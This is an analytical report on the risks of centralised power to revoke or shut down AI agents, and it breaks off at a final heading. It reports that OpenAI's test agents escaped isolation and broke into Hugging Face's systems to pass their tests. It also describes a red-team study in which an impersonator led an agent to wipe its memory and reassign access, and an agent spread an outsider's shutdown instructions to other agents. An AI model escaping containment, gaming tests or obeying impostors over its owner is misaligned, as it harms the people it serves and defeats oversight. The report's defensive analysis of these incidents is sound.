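# The Risks of Centralised Power to Revoke or Shut Down AI Agents

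## What it means to revoke an AI agent and who can do it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and accounts as well as producing text. It can, for example, send an email, change a record or pay a bill. To do this, it needs credentials, which are the digital keys or tokens that let it use an account, tool or service. Revocation means withdrawing an agent's credentials or permission to operate before they expire. It is one kind of stop; others include suspension, withdrawal from the market and shutdown. A revocation authority is the person, company or public body that can order a stop, together with the systems it uses to do so. The revocation channel is the path the order takes to the places that enforce it.

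Firms have long revoked credentials when employees leave or passwords leak. Revoking an AI agent is harder, because agents act quickly, pass work to one another and run across several companies' systems at once. The power to revoke also matters more, because whoever can stop an agent can interrupt the business that relies on it.

### An agent that books travel

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) uses a holiday booking example that is easy to adapt to a firm. Suppose an employee gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a $5,000 budget to book a trip from Los Angeles to Paris for two colleagues. Atlas uses two sub-agents, Skyway for flights and Haven for hotels. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. Another company, the model provider, runs the language model behind Atlas.

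The employee signs a token for Atlas that specifies a budget, an expiry date and a right to delegate. Atlas then issues Skyway a narrower token, which lets it search and hold seats up to $1,500 but not pay, and issues Haven a similar one for rooms. Once the employee approves the plan, Atlas revokes both "hold" tokens and replaces them with tokens that permit payment of exact amounts. Revocation is thus an ordinary step in the work as well as the emergency stop. If the employee revokes Atlas's own token, a hotel's booking service that checks Haven's token will trace the chain of grants back to Atlas, find that Atlas's token has been revoked, and refuse the booking.

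This works only if authority shrinks as it passes down the chain. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' keys to hardware, requires that a sub-agent's mandate cover only services and actions that its parent's mandate includes, and expire no later. Many agents in use have much cruder controls. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, South (2025) warns that agents often impersonate their users, so nobody can tell from a log which of them acted. South proposes a token that identifies both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. Impersonation also makes it harder to stop an agent alone. If Atlas logs in with the employee's own password, the firm can cut Atlas off only by locking out the employee too.

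Even a proper token may not allow precise revocation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. The review rates plain fixed keys, still a common way for one program to log in to another, as the weakest of the credentials it compares, partly because people revoke them by hand and irregularly.

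There is some disagreement about what should happen to Skyway and Haven when Atlas is revoked. In *xChk* (2026), an identity system for agents, deleting a parent agent revokes all its descendants and their keys. *VERA* (2026) objects to stops that broad and would have the order name the specific delegation being withdrawn. If Haven also books rooms for the sales team under a separate, valid authorisation, it could then keep working for them. A revocation may also stop too little. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token, or started a job that no longer checks the original. If Skyway has put a payment in the airline's queue, revoking Atlas's token leaves the payment in the queue.

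### What revocation is not

Pausing a session interrupts one run of an agent, but its credentials stay valid and it can resume where it left off. Deleting the agent's identity, which South calls de-provisioning, goes further than revocation. South argues that an agent that has lost only its credentials may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. Surapani and colleagues are somewhat more wary of deletion. They propose four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion and destroys the audit records. The two positions are compatible if the firm removes the agent's entitlements everywhere and keeps the logs.

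Withdrawing a model from the market ends its supply but may not halt a program already running. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has handled the stopping of machines, Perez (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act poorly connects market withdrawal with stopping a system. The Act gives public authorities powers over a system's availability on the market, but none over the stop function it requires high-risk systems to have. Cutting the electricity is a cruder measure that halts the equipment on that supply and may corrupt the logs investigators would need afterwards.

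### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez also distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, which an ordinary program that holds the account then executes. A halt can therefore act on the program, by revoking a credential or closing an account, regardless of what the model outputs. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent.

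| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New output | Instructions already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's access to a tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program on that server | The model; a copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
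| The model's servers | Model provider | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with tool calls under way |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Access to processors | Chips already in use, because export controls govern buying and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has done in other systems |

Revoking Atlas's tokens halts it at the tool interfaces. Skyway can no longer hold seats, but the program still runs on the firm's server and the model still responds to its requests. If the model provider closes the firm's account instead, Atlas gets no further output from the model, but a booking request it has already sent may still go through. A halt at any point cannot recall a confirmation email or a payment that has already been sent, effects that Perez calls "the blind spot of stop".

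The list is schematic and may not be complete. In a note, Perez adds a seventh possible site, the channel through which a group of agents communicates. The control column matters most for the politics of revocation. In Atlas's case, no single party controls all six sites, and the firm responsible for the agent's conduct controls at most two. Chips are the least developed site, and proposed processors that run only with a valid licence would change who controls it.

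### How the news of a revocation travels

A booking service needs a way to detect that a token is no longer valid. If the service checks only the token's contents, without contacting any other system, revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible", according to Subramanian and Sengupta. There are three basic ways to solve this problem.

The authority can publish *a list of revoked credentials* for the service to check. The web standard for this is the Bitstring Status List, a long string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position. The list is easy to copy and store, but a stored copy lacks any revocations made since its last update. If the authority republishes the list every ten minutes and a hotel keeps its copy for an hour, Haven's token could work for up to seventy minutes after being revoked.

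In a *live status check*, the service asks the authority about the token at the moment of use. This shortens the revocation delay to the time of one network message, but adds that time to every transaction. If the service checks the whole chain, it adds the time once for each link, which means twice for Haven and more for longer chains. Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay is acceptable in most cases.

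With short-lived credentials, the authority issues tokens that expire quickly, and the agent has to keep renewing them. To revoke the agent, the authority declines to renew. With the five-minute tokens that Subramanian and Sengupta suggest, a revoked agent keeps its access for at most five minutes, and for two and a half on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. An agent that runs round the clock needs 288 renewals a day. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a variant in which the parent agent must regularly signal that it is still running. If Atlas stops signalling, Skyway and Haven lose their authority after a bounded delay.

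These designs can work together, and a system can also send out notice of a revocation. Under *Agent Authenticator*, a revocation at the firm's identity provider, the service that manages its logins, triggers a signal that destroys the agent's keys. Revocation is harder when an agent can narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. South regards revocation as largely unsolved for such chains, and suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, so that the damage done before a late revocation has a predictable limit.

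The choice of design also determines what happens when the authority does nothing. With a list, an agent keeps working until somebody revokes it, whereas with renewals it stops unless somebody keeps renewing its tokens. Renewals provide a quick and dependable way to stop an agent, and they also make whoever renews the tokens a party to everything the agent does. In the travel example, the renewer could be the employee's own software or a single company that renews tokens for thousands of firms.

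Designers must also decide what an agent does when it cannot reach the revocation authority. An agent that fails open keeps running, so the authority cannot stop it through a broken channel. Agents that fail closed halt, so one broken channel stops every agent that depends on it. Neither choice is safe in general. If Atlas fails closed after paying for the flights but before paying for the hotel, two people land in Paris with nowhere to sleep. If it fails open while a thief is using its tokens, the thief can keep spending the budget.

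### What an administrator does

Okta, whose software manages logins for other firms, sells a product for agents with what it calls a kill switch. As of June 2026, an administrator had to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent could then get no new tokens, but those it already held stayed valid until they expired, unless the administrator revoked them too. An administrator who disabled Haven but forgot to revoke its token would leave it able to book rooms until the token expired.

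At that time, nothing in the product triggered the stop automatically. Okta advised customers who wanted a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure, so the speed of the stop depended on somebody noticing. The number of agents affected depended on the firm's setup. If several agents got their tokens from one authorization server, disabling it would presumably have denied tokens to all of them.

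Other products let operators choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft promises that the order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no test of that promise.

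### Why people want the power

Most reasons for revoking an agent are routine. Surapani and colleagues list a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls and a detected attempt to feed the agent hostile instructions. A firm that could not withdraw credentials in such cases would be negligent. The case for stronger powers rests on harms that nobody stopped. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that the analysis kept. The unstopped incidents involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a database of harms will hold few cases in which an early stop prevented the harm. That bias is a weaker explanation for the lack of technical means.

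The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it to agents looking for ways to pass their tests, with no human directing the attack. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

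OpenAI had chances to stop earlier. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to a test run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. This was a missed stop, meaning one that was needed but did not happen. On 5 July the company revoked the agents' credentials and took the affected service offline. This halted the agents at the tool interfaces but left the model and the test untouched. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

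OpenAI shut the agents down in stages after an alert on 19 July. It first ended the active test runs. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut off outbound network access. It also found that Hugging Face, which did not yet know who the intruder was, had already replaced two of the stolen credentials. By 23 July OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down, and it had locked away their weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model involved. Four days later it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by 13 July, so these steps were for containment and did not stop the attack itself. The full shutdown took ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer and ran the research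 systems itself.

OpenAI has since changed its rules to require staff to pause the activity when monitors flag the most severe behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rules also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, and its engineers are building a mechanism that would end a test if the people on call do not answer. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is believable but probably generous, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

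### When the power is centralised, and when it overreaches

OpenAI was stopping its own agents on its own systems. The incident is strong evidence that somebody must be able to stop agents quickly, but much weaker evidence that an outside party should be able to stop agents that belong to others.

Power over agents is more centralised the fewer people hold it, the more agents one order reaches, and the less the holder needs the consent of those affected. The employee who revokes Atlas's token affects only one task, which they set up themselves. The firm's Okta administrator can stop every agent in the firm, but answers to the firm. A model provider can halt all its customers' agents at once, without their consent, by refusing to answer requests. Power is more centralised still when a government can give orders to the model provider. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would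 create such a power.

Centralisation is attractive in practice because halting an agent may require coordinated action at several sites. Perez doubts that a single authority over every site is the answer, because it would need a working channel to each site, an order in which to act and a way to confirm that each halt had taken effect. But Perez thinks that splitting the power among several agencies makes coordination worse, and so proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to halt agents at each site and a public emergency power over the infrastructure.

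Overreach occurs when the rightful holder of a stop uses it beyond the purpose, evidence, scope or duration that justifies it. Suppose thieves have copied Atlas's token and the model provider suspends the firm's account. The purpose is to end the theft, so a suspension meant to push the firm into a more expensive contract would be overreach. The evidence might be a log of payments that nobody at the firm approved, but a rumour would not be enough. The proper scope is Atlas and its sub-agents, and perhaps the whole account for an hour while engineers work out what the thieves hold, but not every customer in the travel business. Duration is the easiest limit to neglect, because a stop that began properly can become overreach by lasting too long. If the firm replaces the stolen token on Tuesday and the provider keeps the account shut until Friday to win an argument about fees, the suspension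 after Tuesday is overreach.

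## Why a power to stop agents is also a danger

A power to stop agents can do harm when its holder overreaches, when an attacker seizes it, or when an honest administrator uses it by mistake. A stop that should not have happened, for any of these reasons, is a wrongful stop. Wrongful stops are a serious concern partly because of the same properties that make stops useful.

### The argument

A useful stop must override the agent's user. If the employee who runs Atlas could decline it, so could a thief with the employee's password. It must also be fast, because agents act quickly and a stop that arrives after a payment has gone through does little good. And it must reach many agents, because every agent that depends on a widely used model shares that model's flaws.

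A central power to stop agents lets one order halt many people's agents against their wishes and before they can object. Someone hoping to disrupt a country's businesses would want roughly the same power, because an attacker who can forge a stop order does not have to break into each firm separately. The rightful holder is also tempted to misuse the power, because just threatening a stop may be enough to win a dispute.

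The harm from a wrongful stop grows with reliance on agents. If Atlas were halted today, the firm's staff might spend an afternoon booking travel by hand. The harm would be greater if the firm had let its travel staff go, and far greater if agents were authorising hospital payments and nobody remembered the manual procedure. So the danger can grow for years even if the switch stays the same. A power to stop agents therefore needs protection in proportion to its reach, both to make wrongful orders less likely and to limit how much any one order can halt.

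A reader can accept all of this and still want a strong power. The weakest step in the case for one is the claim that it must reach across many companies. Many emergencies involve one agent or one firm, and a narrow stop would deal with them. Even the OpenAI incident of July 2026 called for a shutdown inside only one company. Much of the disagreement about centralised powers is over how often an emergency will require halting agents across many companies, which is still an open question.

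### Electricity meters with a remote off switch

Anderson and Fuloria made this argument about smart electricity meters in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of these meters, each with a switch that could cut off a home remotely. The companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who did not pay. Moving such a customer to a prepayment meter could take a court order, a home visit and some physical risk to staff, whereas a remote command would cost almost nothing. But the expense of the old procedure had also been a safeguard of sorts, because no company could have sent electricians to ten million homes in one night.

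Anderson and Fuloria imagined a country in which one control centre operates tens of millions of electricity meters. An attacker takes over the centre and orders every meter to cut the supply, then to change its cryptographic key to a value the electricity company does not know. The key change prevents the company from switching the meters back on, so electricians have to bypass them by hand, and some homes go without power for weeks. People die of cold, of failed medical equipment, and of electrocution while trying to reconnect their own supply.

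This attack was hypothetical. Anderson and Fuloria warned that a software bug could have the same effect. They also considered how the switch's rightful holder might use it. Britain planned to route meter communications through a central government system, and they thought a future government might use that system to cut off power to families that missed an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat.

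Incentives make the problem worse. Anderson and Fuloria point out in *On the security economics of electricity metering* that a utility wants to be able to disable any meter remotely to reduce theft. The utility keeps the savings, while the whole country bears the risk of a blackout. A company left to itself will therefore probably build too much shutdown capability and protect it too little.

Anderson and Fuloria proposed several remedies:

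- **Notice.** A meter would tell the customer about a planned move to prepayment and then wait, for perhaps fourteen days, so that a mass attack would become obvious before it took effect.
- **Local override.** A customer whose credit had run out could press a button for a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours.
- **Shared control and rate limits.** Taking over another company's meters would require two companies, or a company and the regulator, and the regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand takeovers a day.
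- **Backup keys.** The meter's maker would keep a second key offline, so that it could regain control if someone stole the first.
- **A milder measure.** In a shortage, the company would raise a household's price from 15p to 150p per unit for two hours and leave the supply on.
- **Scrutiny.** Companies would publish the design and test plan, and make a documented case to regulators that the system was safe.

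Some of these remedies conflict with one another or with the purpose of the switch. An emergency "on" button for everyone would let people steal electricity. If one company had a key to rescue another's customers, anyone who stole it could use it to spread the attack. Requiring fourteen days' notice would prevent the switch from being used to relieve a sudden power shortage.

Some of these remedies suit agents better than others. Fourteen days' notice would be reasonable when a provider wants to close an account over an unpaid bill, but far too long when an agent is emptying a bank account. Local override is the hardest to apply to agents, because the user who would restart the agent may be the person the stop has to override. The milder measure applies well, since the firm could respond to odd behaviour from Atlas by cutting its spending limit to zero while still letting it search for flights.

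### The comparison with access to encrypted messages

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) made a related and better-known argument in *Keys Under Doormats*. They were responding to American and British officials who wanted technology companies to guarantee the authorities a way to read encrypted data. They objected partly because the keys would create "concentrated targets", since anyone who stole them could read whatever the police could read. They also thought that the systems needed to provide this access would introduce security flaws, and they asked which of the world's governments would get access.

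Abelson and colleagues cited real cases. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone used the lawful wiretapping features of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Investigators never established who did it. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Abelson and colleagues also compared the officials' proposal to a requirement that all aircraft be controllable from the ground. Ground control would help in a hijacking, but its risks are so large that nobody takes the idea very seriously. The comparison arguably fits a stop for agents better than it fits encryption, because ground control and a stop for agents both let a distant authority override the operator.

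The analogy does not extend to secrecy. A wrongful stop denies people a service but does not reveal their secrets. A thief who gets a key to stored messages can read every message it protects, and nobody can make those messages secret again. Companies had been reducing this risk through forward secrecy, which means deleting each temporary key after use, and Abelson and colleagues objected that guaranteed access would force companies to abandon the practice. A power to revoke agents does not require giving up a similar protection, because Atlas's tokens already have to be revocable for ordinary reasons. If a thief steals the revocation key, the authority can replace it and reconnect the agents.

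A mass stop is also much easier to notice than a wiretap. The Greek wiretap was discovered only when some text messages failed to arrive, whereas a firm whose agents have all halted will know within minutes. But a stop aimed at one company might be mistaken for an ordinary outage.

So the advice to legislators in *Keys Under Doormats*, to reject such proposals unless officials could answer a long list of questions, only partly applies here, though its warning about concentrated targets still holds. The secrecy problem may also return. An authority needs evidence to decide when to stop an agent, and if it collects that evidence by monitoring what agents do, its logs will contain the private business of everyone who uses those agents.

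### What a wrongful stop costs

Even an escalator's emergency button involves a trade-off between missed and wrongful stops. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But a needless press can also injure people, because the steps halt abruptly. Washington's transit authority once kept its buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Fear of wrongful stops can evidently make missed stops more likely.

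Engineers can ease this conflict by making the stop gentler. For non-emergency halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that slowed the steps to rest over about five feet. The 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Perez also recounts the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where firefighters attending a fire on a parked oil train followed railway instructions and shut down its locomotive, which had been supplying the air brakes. The train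 rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Halting Atlas after it has paid for the flights but not the hotel creates a smaller version of the same problem.

The best evidence on a mass failure comes from an accident at CrowdStrike, a security company. Its software runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. This gives the software wide access to the computers it protects. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed computers that received it. Television stations went off the air, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled appointments. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike itself had sent the faulty update through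 a central channel that its customers trusted.

The outage affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Health care firms lost $1.9 billion of this and banks $1.1 billion, and insurance would probably cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. Parametrix's chief executive told Reuters that worldwide losses could reach $15 billion, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes*.

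These estimates are rough. Parametrix, which sells insurance against similar failures, published its figure within a week of the outage. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* reports that Delta's chief executive put the airline's cost at $500 million. That is more than half of what Parametrix attributed to all six airlines on its list, although Delta was by then talking about a lawsuit and had reason to estimate high.

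The faulty update was live for only 78 minutes, but recovery took days. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), just over 97% of its Windows installations were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the update. The 99% figure was within the normal weekly variation. Agents would probably recover faster than crashed computers, because an authority can reissue a token remotely, but somebody would still have to find and repair the tasks the agents had left half done.

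CrowdStrike's remedies included releasing such updates in stages and giving customers control over them, as Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains. These measures resemble the rate limits and local override that Anderson and Fuloria recommended fourteen years earlier.

### Weighing missed stops against wrongful ones

An invented example shows how the reach of a power to stop agents can change how we should judge it. The figures in the example are not estimates of real risks.

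Suppose a country gives one authority the power to halt a large class of agents. Each year there is a 1% chance of an emergency in which the agents would cause a $100 billion loss, and a stop would avert half of it. The power's expected benefit is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. There is also a 5% chance each year of a wrongful mass stop that costs $5 billion, for an expected cost of $0.25 billion. The expected net gain is $0.25 billion a year, so the country should want the power.

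If the authority's channel reached ten times as many agents, and a wrongful stop cost ten times as much, the expected cost would rise to $2.5 billion a year and exceed the expected benefit. Making the stop more effective would not be enough to change this, because even a stop that averted the entire $100 billion loss would be worth only $1 billion a year. The authority would have to make wrongful stops rarer or narrower. To restore the original balance by making them rarer, it would have to cut their probability from 5% to 0.5%.

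| Case (billions of dollars a year) | Expected benefit | Expected cost of wrongful stops | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original power | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Ten times the reach | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Ten times the reach, wrongful stops cut to 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Ten times the reach, and an emergency that would cost $1 trillion | 5.0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

The example may understate the danger of the wider power. If one provider's agents halt, firms can switch to another provider, but if every provider's agents halt, firms have no alternative, so the harm may grow faster than the power's reach. A power with wider reach should also attract more attackers, who can time an attack to do the most damage.

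In the last row of the table, however, the emergency would cost $1 trillion, and the wider power is worth having even with a 5% chance of a wrongful stop each year. Someone who thinks agents could cause a catastrophe on that scale, or one that kills a large share of humanity, will accept many wrongful stops for a modest chance of preventing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size and likelihood of the worst case, and nobody has good data on either.

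Incident records do not settle whether missed stops or wrongful stops are the more pressing problem. Most of the AI incidents that Perez studied went unstopped, but a database of harms from AI systems is poor evidence about wrongful stops, which cause harm by taking a working system away.

### Objections

A formal power to stop AI agents could add a new danger, even though model providers can already cut off their customers. The existing power is spread over competing companies, each of which loses revenue when it halts its customers' agents. A government that can give orders to all of them combines these separate powers and does not lose that revenue. Anderson and Fuloria had a similar worry about smart meters. Energy companies could already cut people off, but the meters made it cheap and let them cut off many customers at once. A state can also act through a provider without a purpose-built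 channel. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all their users. Anyone who fears a mass stop therefore has reason to fear the existing power too, and a public law could add requirements for reasons, time limits and appeals that a private contract lacks.

A harder objection to answer is that a wrongful stop can be undone and a catastrophe cannot. That is a good reason to err towards stopping agents when there is credible evidence of a catastrophe, but lifting a stop order does not always undo its effects. It cannot bring back a patient who died because a hospital's systems were down, and the attacker in the meter scenario deliberately makes the stop hard to reverse. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies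 later went bankrupt, although the spill itself may account for some of that. Wrongful stops can also make later catastrophes more likely if people who have suffered a few of them move their agents beyond the authority's reach.

The third objection is that any check slows a stop that may be urgent. Abelson and colleagues described a similar problem. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police wanted access too quickly for either to be practical. Demanding instant mass stops would likewise rule out some of the best protections, including approval by several people.

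However, some checks take almost no time. A system can verify who sent an order, limit how many agents it covers and make it expire after a day unless somebody renews it. Speed also depends on whether people use the powers they have. People near Boston could have pressed the escalator button without permission, and OpenAI's on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test run in June 2026, but neither group did.

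A check that causes delay is worth more when the power to stop agents has a wider reach. In the invented example, suppose a check cuts the chance of a wrongful stop from 5% to 0.5%, but the delay reduces the harm averted by a rightful stop from $50 billion to $40 billion. The delay costs $0.1 billion a year in expectation, while the check saves $0.225 billion a year with the original power and $2.25 billion with the wider one. This favours letting one person halt a single agent immediately but requiring stronger checks before anyone can halt a million. The objection still applies to an emergency that is over in minutes and spreads across many companies, because even a short delay could remove most of the benefit of a stop.

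## Stops issued by an attacker

A forged stop is one issued by someone with no right to issue it. An attacker can imitate a stop order, deceive the authority into giving one, or take over the keys or computers that the authority uses to send them. Deception is a borderline case because the order is genuine and comes from an authority entitled to give it, but the attacker has still decided whose agent halts. Each route needs its own defence. Signing stop orders defeats simple imitation, but it does not protect against false evidence or an attacker who has stolen the signing key.

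### The Polish railway's emergency signal

Many Polish trains carry a radio that applies the emergency brakes when it receives a "radio-stop" signal. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone imitated the signal near Szczecin, in the north-west, and halted more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the weekend. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reported another 25 on the following Tuesday. Nobody was injured in the weekend's stops, according to ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs*.

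Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over three false signals on the Sunday morning. It is less clear who sent the others. Some railway staff heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, which suggests Russian saboteurs or someone imitating them. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) also cites a leading cybersecurity website's view that a prank was most likely.

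The trains' radios used no encryption, as a security expert explains in Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains*, so the equipment on a train could not distinguish a railway worker's stop signal from an outsider's. People misuse the stop signal several hundred times a year, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, and the August cases did not exceed the usual number.

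The railway could tolerate this because a false signal does limited harm. Radio-stop only brakes trains within range and cannot change their routes or the signals along the track, and a stationary train is usually safe. A driver who sees something on the line also needs to send a warning that works every time. A check that wrongly rejected the warning could kill people, so the railway in effect accepted many wrongful stops to avoid a missed one.

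This trade-off would be much worse for AI agents. Halting an agent halfway through a payment may leave it in an unsafe state. The forger on the Polish railway also had to be near the trains, whereas an attacker could send an unauthenticated stop over the internet from anywhere and reach every agent at once.

The standard remedy for forged stop orders is a digital signature. The authority signs each order with a private key that only it holds. A recipient, such as a hotel's booking service, can check the signature with a public key that anyone may have. The order also needs a date and a serial number, because otherwise someone could record a genuine stop and send it again a month later.

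### An agent that trusted a display name

Some AI agents take stop orders in ordinary conversation, where messages are rarely signed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe what can go wrong. They invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

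Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with few limits on the commands it could run there. It had an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Its owner controlled its settings, and everyone else was classed as a non-owner. Researchers could try whatever they liked. Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases in which something went wrong and several in which an agent resisted.

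A researcher tried to get an agent called Ash to obey orders that only its owner, Chris, should have been able to give. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused because it noticed that the account's ID number, which stays the same when the display name changes, was wrong. The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and accepted the name.

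It is unclear how far the resulting shutdown went. According to the case summary in *Agents of Chaos*, Ash complied with a system shutdown, but according to a screenshot caption, it began preparing one. The impostor also did severe damage by getting Ash to wipe the files that held its memory, tool settings and record of past dealings with people, and to reassign administrative access.

Ash could presumably have checked the account number in the private channel too, but nothing required it to. Its successful check in the first channel had depended on what was in the conversation at the time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's standing instructions, but warn that this works only on Discord and that other platforms may not offer a stable identifier.

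In two other cases, outsiders used persuasion to try to stop an agent, without posing as its owner. In one, a researcher whose name Ash had published without permission complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash then agreed to leave the server and refused to help other users. It had been promising to leave for over an hour when Chris told it to stay, and it agreed at once.

In the other case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the Discord server, kept in an online document the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a holiday on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to get it to shut down. The paper does not report that Flux obeyed. Ash also shared the constitution with a third agent, unprompted, so one outsider's instructions could have spread through the group.

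*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen. It identifies types of failure but does not measure their rates, as *ClawSafety* (2026), a later benchmark, notes. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The software was also at an early stage, and the models are no longer the latest. Better models would probably resist more of these tricks, but a display name would still not prove identity.

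It is safer to stop an agent by revoking its credentials through a separate, authenticated control than by sending it a message, because the stop then does not depend on the agent's judgement about who is writing to it. A firm might still let any employee ask an agent to pause, since a pause is easy to undo, but require proof of identity before the agent deletes files or gives up its credentials.

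### A genuine order based on false evidence

A signature shows who gave an order, but not whether the reasons for it were true. The system that websites use to prove their identity illustrates this. A company called a certificate authority issues each site a certificate containing a public key, and the site's owner keeps the matching private key secret. If the private key leaks, someone else can pose as the site, so industry rules require the authority to revoke the certificate within 24 hours of learning of the leak.

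*How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (2017), by the security writer Hanno Böck, describes a test of how carefully certificate authorities checked reports of leaked private keys. Böck anonymously registered two web domains and got a free test certificate for one from Symantec and for the other from Comodo. Böck then published a fake private key for each certificate and reported it along with several real leaked keys. Each fake combined the certificate's public key, which anyone can copy, with private values that did not match it. Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key, but Symantec revoked the certificate it had issued.

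Symantec had apparently compared only the public parts. A proper check would have tested whether the private key worked, for example by signing a message with it and verifying the signature against the certificate. When Böck searched for instructions on making this check, almost all the guides he found were wrong, including one on Comodo's website.

Symantec's response afterwards was arguably worse than its original mistake. Böck told the company that the key was faulty, then asked, as the domain's owner, why the certificate had been revoked. Symantec's support staff answered that the private key had been compromised. An ordinary customer would have had no way to learn that the evidence was fake, and so no basis for an appeal.

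This was one test of two companies, on domains that Böck owned, so it cannot show how common the fault was. But Böck thought Symantec would very likely have revoked other people's certificates on similar evidence and taken their sites offline. An attacker would not have needed to break into Symantec or the victim's site.

### Why automatic triggers invite deception

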